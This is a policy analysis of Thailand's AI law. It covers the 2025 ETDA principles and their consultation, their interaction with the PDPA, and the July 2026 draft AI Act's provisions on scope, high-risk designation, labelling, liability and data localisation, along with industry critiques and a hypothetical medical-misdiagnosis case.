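Respondents also doubted whether sectoral regulators were ready to supervise AI. The objection was serious because the whole scheme relied on them. The Bank of Thailand was about to publish its own draft AI guidelines, but a regulator with no AI specialists might list nothing for years, or copy another country's list without checking that it suited Thailand.

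The other worry was AI sovereignty, roughly how far Thailand should depend on foreign models and computing. The principles did little to address this, though officials were considering common benchmarks for Thai-language models. The main response came from outside the law in April 2026, when, Tanaset reports, state research bodies unveiled ThaiLLM, a language model that runs entirely on a supercomputer in Thailand.

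BSA (2026) says it met MDES and ETDA on 7 May, two days before the hearing opened. In its submission of 7 June, BSA asked for rules that focus on high-risk uses and follow international practice. It also asked for support for content provenance standards, which record where a file came from, and protection for creative works made with AI.

*Comments of ACT* (2025) is a letter from the App Association, which represents small software developers. It argues that the law should give those in the supply chain who have the knowledge and ability to reduce risk an incentive to do so. That is compatible with separate duties for providers and deployers. But the letter sets out ten general principles and does not discuss any of ETDA's specific proposals, so it is weak evidence of how small developers would have coped with them.

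Thai companies gave more specific advice. Touchapon Kraisingkorn, head of AI Labs at Amity Group, suggested defining high-risk and prohibited AI by measurable criteria such as the number of users and the potential damage. Companies could then have estimated whether their systems fell into either category before a regulator published a list, although counting users would miss a system that seriously harms a few people. Touchapon also wanted lighter compliance requirements for smaller firms regardless of their age, certified AI auditors, a public portal for incidents, and labelling that was voluntary at first. Pochara Arayakarnkul, who runs the consultancy Bluebik, warned that the definition of AI could have significant implications.

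Critics are harder to identify. Tun-atiruj (2025), in *Thailand's draft AI rules are 'too broad' and raise privacy concerns*, cites experts who found the rules too broad and objected that medium-risk AI would have no safeguards. The second objection is fair, since ONDE's decree had at least imposed transparency duties on limited-risk systems. Published accounts of the hearing do not name any Thai civil society group or university among the respondents. Such groups may have sent comments, but the surviving public record mostly covers companies and trade associations, several of them American.

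### The missed cabinet date

In June 2025, Leesa-nguansuk reported that ETDA planned to submit the draft to the cabinet by the end of July. ETDA missed that date. After the hearing, Norton Rose Fulbright wrote that ETDA was still revising the principles, might hold another hearing and would probably need until late 2025. Digital Policy Alert's timeline has no entry between the close of the hearing and the consultation on the full draft Act that opened on 9 July 2026. In August 2026, Tanaset still listed cabinet review among the remaining steps.

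Published accounts give no official reason. The timetable was already tight, since the hearing closed on 23 June and left ETDA about five weeks to review the comments and revise the text. Political changes probably contributed too. The Constitutional Court suspended Prime Minister Paetongtarn Shinawatra on 1 July 2025 and removed her from office in August. By late September, Chaichanok Chidchob was the incoming digital minister.

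The outgoing government had set up a National AI Committee under the prime minister, but the committee met only twice and had no list of top priorities, according to Djitt Laowatana of the Thai Chamber of Commerce. *New DES minister urged to prioritise AI* (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025), which quotes Djitt, reports that three industry organisations wanted the new minister to put AI policy first. They mainly asked for domestic technology, digital taxes and action against scams, so there was little sign of business pressing for the AI law. Work on the law continued, and the National Digital Economy and Society Committee, which the minister chairs, reviewed the core structure of a draft Act on 29 June 2026.

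### The Personal Data Protection Act

While the AI law was pending, the Personal Data Protection Act B.E. 2562 (2019), or PDPA, governed much of what AI companies do with information about people. It has applied in full since June 2022. The Act distinguishes controllers, which decide how to collect and use personal data, from processors, which handle it on a controller's instructions.

A controller needs a lawful basis to process personal data. Consent is the default, but section 24 lists alternatives, such as performing a contract or pursuing a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not override. Section 26 usually requires explicit consent for sensitive data, including health, religion, criminal records and biometrics. The PDPA also covers companies abroad that offer goods or services to people in Thailand, even free of charge, or that monitor their behaviour there.

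The 2025 principles would have relaxed these rules inside the sandbox. Section 21 of the PDPA generally limits a controller to using data for the purpose it announced when it collected them. A hospital that took scans to treat patients would normally have to ask them again before letting a developer train software on the scans, and many former patients would be impossible to find. Under the principles, a sandbox participant could have reused such data if the project served the public interest.

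This would not necessarily have required amending the PDPA, because section 21 allows data to be used for a new purpose where another law permits it, and the AI Act could have been that law. But scans are sensitive data, so the project would also have had to fit one of the exceptions in section 26.

It is hard to decide what counts as the public interest. A tool that detects tuberculosis plausibly qualifies, but its developer may also intend to sell it abroad. The EU's AI Act has a similar sandbox rule, which lists the permitted fields and requires the data to be kept in an isolated environment and deleted afterwards. The Thaiger mentions "strict conditions" for the Thai version, but none of the published summaries sets them out. Without such conditions, an agreement between a company and an agency could have overridden a promise made to patients who had no part in the negotiation.

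The principles would have added to the PDPA's protections on automated decisions. The Act lets people see, correct and sometimes delete their data, and object to some uses of it, but it has no equivalent of Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts significant decisions made solely by machine. A customer whose bank refuses a loan can therefore ask for the data but has no right under the PDPA to have a person reconsider the decision. The principles would have given the customer an explanation and a way to contest the refusal, at least if the Bank of Thailand had listed credit scoring as high-risk.

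The Personal Data Protection Committee (PDPC), the regulator under the PDPA, released draft guidelines on personal data in the development and use of AI on 17 February 2026, ahead of the AI law. It allowed only eight days for comment. The guidelines are not binding, but they indicate how the PDPC is likely to interpret and enforce the Act. A summary alongside Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) describes how they assign responsibility. An organisation that uses AI is a controller if it decides the purpose, chooses the input data and keeps the output. A model provider that only follows the organisation's instructions is generally a processor. A provider that uses the organisation's data to train or fine-tune its own model may also become a controller. The draft recommends contracts that prohibit such training.

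These roles do not fully match those in the AI principles, which placed the main risk management duties on the provider. A bank that rents a chatbot would be the deployer under the AI law and the controller under the PDPA. Its customers would therefore complain to it first about any misuse of their data, even though the provider may be the only party that knows how the model works. The bank would need a contract that gives it the information to answer them, but a small bank has little bargaining power against a large foreign provider.

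Members of parliament have also proposed changing the PDPA, through a House of Representatives bill that was open for comment from 16 July to 15 August 2026. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the bill would define "government agency", a term the Act uses but does not fully define, and restructure the lawful bases along the lines of the GDPR. The sponsors consider the current framework inflexible for both government and business. Clearer alternatives to consent could help AI developers, who often cannot ask everyone whose data they want to use.

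The bill would also extend the exemption for state agencies to cover preventing corruption, in addition to work such as national security and anti-money laundering. The National Anti-Corruption Commission could then run personal data through an AI system in its investigations without complying with the PDPA. An official wrongly flagged by the software would have to rely on an AI law for notice or an explanation. None of the bill's three main changes would give people new rights over automated decisions.

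## The 2026 draft AI Act, its critics and its prospects

In July 2026 ETDA turned its principles into a full draft Act. The draft is stricter than the principles, mainly because it would make companies pay for some harm without proof of fault and would let a committee require certain AI systems to process data inside Thailand.

Sources give different dates for the draft's release. Tilleke & Gibbins gives 2 July, while Rajah & Tann and Baker McKenzie lawyers Santirongyuth, Anurukwongkul and colleagues (2026) give 9 July. On 7 July, Tun-atiruj (2026), in *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach*, was still describing a draft that the news service MLex had obtained. The text probably circulated for a week before ETDA formally opened the hearing on 9 July.

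### What the draft covers

Section 3 extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects people in Thailand. Tilleke & Gibbins lists three exemptions: personal and household use, university research approved by an ethics committee, and development work before a product reaches users. The government could add more by Royal Decree.

BSA discussed the draft section by section in its filing of 14 August 2026. The filing quotes section 5, which defines an AI system as one "developed using artificial intelligence techniques" that produces outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. ONDE's 2022 decree listed these techniques, but the draft doesn't specify them. BSA proposes replacing the phrase with the OECD's wording, under which an AI system infers how to produce its outputs, so that the Act excludes ordinary rule-based software.

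Section 33 prohibits AI that manipulates people through subliminal techniques and AI that causes unfair discrimination on a broad scale by processing irrelevant data. A national AI committee could add other serious risks by announcement. ONDE's decree would have banned real-time face recognition in public places. The published summaries of the 2026 draft do not mention this practice, so it would apparently be legal unless the committee prohibited it.

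Under section 35, AI becomes high-risk only when a Royal Decree designates it. The government can issue such a decree for AI that affects national security, health, the environment, energy, communications, transport or public utilities, if the agency supervising that field considers it necessary. The high-risk tier could therefore be empty when the Act comes into force. Another decree could require companies to notify a regulator, register or obtain a licence before deploying certain systems.

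Section 35 does not include hiring or lending among its fields. Under the 2025 principles, a central agency could have listed recruitment software itself, but the new draft seems to lack that option. The Bank of Thailand's policy covers lending by banks, but a rejected job applicant would again have little to rely on beyond general law. BSA, an industry group, asks ETDA to treat consequential decisions about hiring, dismissal, credit, healthcare and housing as high-risk, which would protect people better on this point than the government's draft.

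### Duties and labels

Once a decree designates a system, sections 36 to 40 apply. The provider must make it fit for purpose, transparent, fair and subject to meaningful human control. The regulator may issue guidelines in 13 areas, including bias prevention, cybersecurity and complaint handling. Deployers must manage risks, follow the provider's instructions, assign capable staff to oversee the system and limit the damage from incidents. They must also keep logs for at least six months and report unforeseen risks.

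The summaries do not mention the rights to an explanation and an appeal that the 2025 principles proposed, or the copyright exception. BSA says it has contributed to an ETDA working group on AI and copyright, so the agency may be handling copyright separately.

BSA says section 40 requires foreign providers of high-risk AI to appoint a coordinator in Thailand, whereas Tilleke & Gibbins says all foreign providers serving Thai users must appoint a local representative. It adds that the representative's powers depend on the type of system. Perhaps every foreign provider would need a local contact, but only some would need a representative who can act for them "without any limitation of liability".

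The rules on AI-generated content in sections 43 to 46 apply even without a high-risk decree. Developers of systems that generate or alter images, audio or video must assess the risks and embed machine-readable marks. Anyone who publishes AI content must disclose that AI made or changed it if the content concerns certain subjects, including elections, national security, investments, the properties of food and drugs, and impersonation. Platforms must assess risks, give users a way to report content, check and label AI material, and publish a yearly summary. These duties partly address the 2025 complaint that medium-risk AI had no safeguards. But BSA points out that the draft defines neither "developer" nor "platform provider", so a company that adapts someone else's image generator could not be sure which duties it had.

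### Contracts, data and experiments

Sections 48 and 49 concern AI services for state agencies and for organisations that run critical infrastructure, which under Thailand's Cybersecurity Act includes banks and public health. The committee could designate such services as "contract-controlled" and prescribe terms in seven categories, including security, termination and the transfer of data abroad. If a contract omitted a prescribed term, the law would treat the term as included.

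Section 50 would let the committee require state agencies and infrastructure organisations to use AI that processes data in Thailand, to protect "data of national importance". Published summaries of the 2025 principles mention no such power. The Phuket News reported that the ministry's permanent secretary said in June 2025 that the principles were not meant to hamper investment. Foreign cloud companies had less reason to doubt that assurance before section 50 was drafted.

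The draft keeps the sandbox. Digital Policy Alert's *Electronic Transactions Development Agency opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) also lists data reuse among the draft's provisions, and Tilleke & Gibbins reports that the Big Data Institute, a state body, would run the data-sharing infrastructure. The summaries do not explain when a participant could reuse personal data. When granting investment incentives, the government could favour companies that follow recognised good practice.

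### Liability and enforcement

Section 62 would make companies jointly liable for damage arising from violations of the Act, whether or not they acted intentionally or carelessly. Under the 2025 principles, a victim might have had to prove carelessness. Section 62 would remove that burden, but the victim would still have to show a violation and the damage it caused.

BSA counts two defences and Tilleke & Gibbins counts three: force majeure, the victim's own act or omission, and compliance with an official order. The difference is probably only in the numbering. ETDA seems to have borrowed the defences from section 77 of the PDPA, which already imposes liability without fault for misuse of personal data. Section 77 lists the same three defences in two numbered items, with force majeure and the victim's own conduct sharing the first.

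Administrative fines would range from 1 million to 5 million baht. The maximum, about $150,000, equals the highest administrative fine under the PDPA but is far below the EU's maximum of 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover. A large company would have more to fear from damages or from losing access to the market.

It is less clear who would supervise the Act. Rajah & Tann finds that the draft does not clearly designate a single regulator, and expects sectoral regulators to write much of the detail. Tanaset describes a new National AI Committee with legal powers, while Digital Policy Alert's *Electronic Transactions Development Agency closes consultation on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) says the Act would designate an existing committee. Both may be right if the Act gives legal powers to a body that already exists. Together, the accounts suggest that the committee would set policy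 and widen the prohibitions, sectoral regulators would propose high-risk systems, and ETDA would handle enforcement.

According to Tanaset, ETDA could order corrections, suspend a service or block it. Tilleke & Gibbins says the regulator could issue only the corrective order on its own. It would need the minister's approval and a court order to suspend or recall a system, and if the provider still did not comply, it could ask the court to have internet providers block the system. BSA also describes suspension and recall as court-ordered. The principles would have let officials order a halt themselves, so the draft gives companies some added protection on this point.

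### A missed tumour

Suppose a Singaporean company supplies a private hospital in Bangkok with software that reads chest X-rays on servers in Singapore. The software fails to detect a tumour, the radiologist relies on the result, and the patient learns of the cancer 14 months later. Much of what happens next would depend on decisions the draft leaves for later.

| Matter | Settled in the draft | Left for later |
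|---|---|---|
| Reach | Section 3 covers the company because the patient is in Thailand | Nothing |
| Status | Health is one of the fields in section 35 | A Royal Decree must designate the software as high-risk |
| Representative | A foreign provider of high-risk AI needs one in Thailand | The high-risk decree |
| Logs | The hospital must keep them for at least six months | The high-risk decree |
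| Contract | The committee may prescribe terms | The committee must designate the service and write the terms |
| Servers | The committee may require processing in Thailand | The committee must decide that this service needs it |
| Compensation | Joint liability without fault for violations | The high-risk decree, which creates most of the duties a company could violate |

Without the high-risk decree, the company would have few duties to violate, and section 62 would probably not help the patient. Thailand's 2008 product liability law already makes businesses jointly liable for unsafe goods without proof of fault. But it is uncertain whether software on a server in Singapore counts as goods, so the patient might have to prove negligence.

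With the decree, the patient could sue the hospital, the company or both. Suppose a court found that the software was not fit for purpose because the company had never tested it on lungs scarred by tuberculosis. As BSA interprets section 62, the hospital might have to pay even if it had followed every instruction, and then try to recover the money from the company. The company could not avoid liability by blaming the radiologist, but it might have a defence if the patient had ignored a letter asking them to return for another scan.

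By then, the hospital could have lawfully deleted the logs, since it has to keep them for only six months and the disease can go unnoticed for years. It would probably still have the X-ray, but perhaps no record of what the software reported or which version was running.

If the company and the hospital had met all their duties and the software still missed the tumour, there would be no violation. Even accurate diagnostic software makes mistakes, and section 62 would not compensate patients for those.

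### BSA's case against the draft

BSA wants ETDA to delete section 62. It argues that the section imposes the same unlimited liability on high-risk and low-risk AI, which conflicts with a risk-based law. This argument overstates the problem, because a low-risk system has few duties to violate. The idea is also not new to Thai law, since it already appears in the PDPA and the product liability law. Joint liability also means the patient does not have to work out which of two companies failed, when only the companies can see the contract and the code.

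BSA's argument about fairness between the companies is stronger. A small clinic could have to pay for a flaw it had no way of detecting in a foreign model. As a fallback, BSA proposes dividing liability according to what each company controls and protecting those that follow recognised standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. ETDA could use that division to decide how the companies share the compensation, while still letting the patient recover the full amount from either.

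The objection to section 50 is mostly practical. Security software learns from attacks on customers worldwide, so a tool that can process data only in Thailand may miss an attack that first appeared in Brazil. BSA also fears that the rule would keep state agencies from using the best foreign services. The case for the rule is that a hospital or power company should not depend entirely on servers that another government controls. Tanaset describes a broader effort to strengthen control over critical AI infrastructure, which includes ThaiLLM. Reducing this dependence is a reasonable aim, but section 50 does not define "data of national importance", so it is unclear how far the rule would extend. BSA's alternative, a published list of government uses with a direct link to national security, would serve the same aim with less uncertainty.

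The PDPA already regulates transfers of personal data abroad. Tanaset reports that the PDPC set up a certification scheme in February 2026 for corporate groups that send data between countries, and was approving applications by April. BSA worries that a company could satisfy the PDPC and still break a contract term prescribed under section 49. The X-ray company could face that problem. But the overlap is partial, because the PDPA does not cover data that do not identify anyone, such as the layout of a power grid. ETDA could remove most of the conflict by letting the PDPA alone govern transfers of personal data.

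BSA also objects to contract terms that companies may not know about when they sign, and contrasts them with the EU's voluntary clauses for public buyers. Thailand already uses a similar approach in its Consumer Protection Act, which has long let a committee control contracts in chosen industries and treats required terms as included even when a contract omits them. But that law protects people who cannot negotiate with a business, and many of the buyers under the draft AI Act would be ministries and banks. A small public hospital buying from a large foreign supplier has a stronger claim to this protection than they do.

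BSA warns that each regulator could start its own high-risk designations, so the same technology might be high-risk in one industry but not in another. Sometimes that would be right, since an image model that sorts holiday photographs does not need the same safeguards as one that reads X-rays. ETDA's preference for sectoral regulators also has official support. ThaiPR.net's *ถอดบทเรียน "AIGW 2026"* (2026), an account of the agency's AI Governance Week, stresses that AI rules must connect with existing laws and sectoral mechanisms. The cabinet would also have to approve each decree and could reject inconsistent ones. BSA's more useful request is that decrees specify particular uses rather than whole categories of AI, and that security tools be presumed low-risk.

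The open-ended prohibition in section 33 is harder to defend. The committee could ban a type of AI without criteria, a hearing or a vote in parliament. ETDA could argue that new harms appear faster than parliament can legislate, but the EU can add a prohibition only by amending its AI Act. BSA would prefer to remove the prohibited tier, which would also lift the ban on subliminal manipulation. Its fallback, a closed list reviewed periodically, is more convincing.

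On compliance, BSA also wants foreign companies to be free to base their representative anywhere, although a patient in Bangkok would find it much easier to sue someone in Thailand. It also asks ETDA to accept C2PA, an open provenance standard, rather than create a Thai one. The draft already allows international standards, so this request should be easy to grant.

The timetable is a bigger problem. Under section 2, the chapters on risk and supervision take effect 180 days after publication, possibly before the decrees and guidelines exist. BSA wants a period of 12 to 18 months, counted from the date of those rules. Providers would have no high-risk duties until a decree designated their systems as high-risk, and each decree could set its own grace period. Companies that must label content would have less time to prepare, because their duties could begin before the committee had chosen a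 standard.

### Existing law first

Some Thai officials doubt that the country needs a strict law soon. Pachara Naripthaphan, a board member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued this in Post Today's *พชร เสนอ 4 ทางกำกับ AI* (September 2026). He would regulate AI according to risk but use existing law for immediate problems such as cloned voices in scams and discrimination in hiring. He also wants Thailand to take clear positions in digital trade talks and to review its rules regularly with companies, academics and civil society. He considers Singapore's practical guidelines a better model than the EU's law, and thinks the government should study a law's effects before drafting it.

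His approach works well for scams, because fraud is a crime whatever tool the criminal uses. It works less well for hiring, since applicants cannot complain about software they do not know exists. Section 35 does not seem to cover hiring either, so the draft offers little more than Pachara's plan on this issue.

The privacy regulator also wants companies to act now. In *Thailand urges businesses to use privacy law to strengthen AI governance*, PDPC chair Thienchai Na Nakorn told Galvez (2026) that the PDPA already provides an enforceable framework for AI that processes personal data. He said the PDPC would release practical guidance later in the year. Companies therefore have a reason not to wait for an AI law. The PDPA does not make such a law unnecessary, though, because it gives the X-ray patient rights over their data but no general remedy for a wrong diagnosis.

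### The route to enactment

After reviewing the comments, ETDA has to consult other agencies and revise the text. MDES then submits it to the cabinet for approval in principle. If the cabinet approves, the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, examines the bill. A committee that coordinates with the House of Representatives considers it next, before it goes to the House and then the Senate. At AI Governance Week, the Council's representatives said that the law should protect people without burdening innovation more than necessary, so the Council's review may change the broad powers that the draft gives its committee.

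Rajah & Tann expects the law to take between six and 24 months to pass and come into force. Six months can't apply to the risk duties, because with the 180-day delay, parliament would have had to pass the Act by about the time the hearing closed. Twenty-four months would mean mid-2028, which is close to Baker McKenzie's earlier forecast of 2028 or 2029 and later than the 2027 date in the government's roadmap.

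By late October 2026 the bill had not visibly moved beyond ETDA. Bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ ‘ร่างกฎหมาย‘ 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026) reported that on 20 October the cabinet reviewed the progress of 39 bills it had already approved. Five were with the Council of State, two with the coordinating committee, 21 in the House and 11 in the Senate. The article names all seven bills in the first two groups, and the AI Act is not among them. It names only some of the bills in the two houses, but the AI Act is very unlikely to have got that far, since its hearing closed in mid-August.

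On 18 November, Post Today's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026) reported that ETDA was still promoting the draft and planning a governance sandbox. No published account describes a revised text or a cabinet decision. Chaichanok Chidchob, who took over the ministry in autumn 2025, was still in charge in August 2026, so a change of minister does not explain the wait.

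His ministry has also been trying to get more people to use AI. Xinhua's *Thailand launches state-backed AI access scheme after 1.3 mln sign-ups* (2026) describes a programme to give up to 5 million citizens access to commercial AI tools. According to figures cited by the ministry, 12.4% of working-age Thais used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 17.8% worldwide and 63.4% in Singapore. According to Spring News' *ETDA เปิดวิสัยทัศน์ปี 2570* (2026), ETDA's plans for 2027 include impact assessments, risk testing and training, all of which it can pursue without a new Act.

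Vietnam has moved faster than Thailand. Its National Assembly passed a risk-based AI law in December 2025, the first dedicated AI law in Southeast Asia, and it took effect in March 2026. Rajah & Tann sees this as a sign that the region's rules are beginning to converge. Companies that sell in both countries will already have had to classify their systems for Vietnam, so a similar Thai law should be cheaper to follow. ETDA can also watch how Vietnamese regulators apply their law before settling the Thai text.
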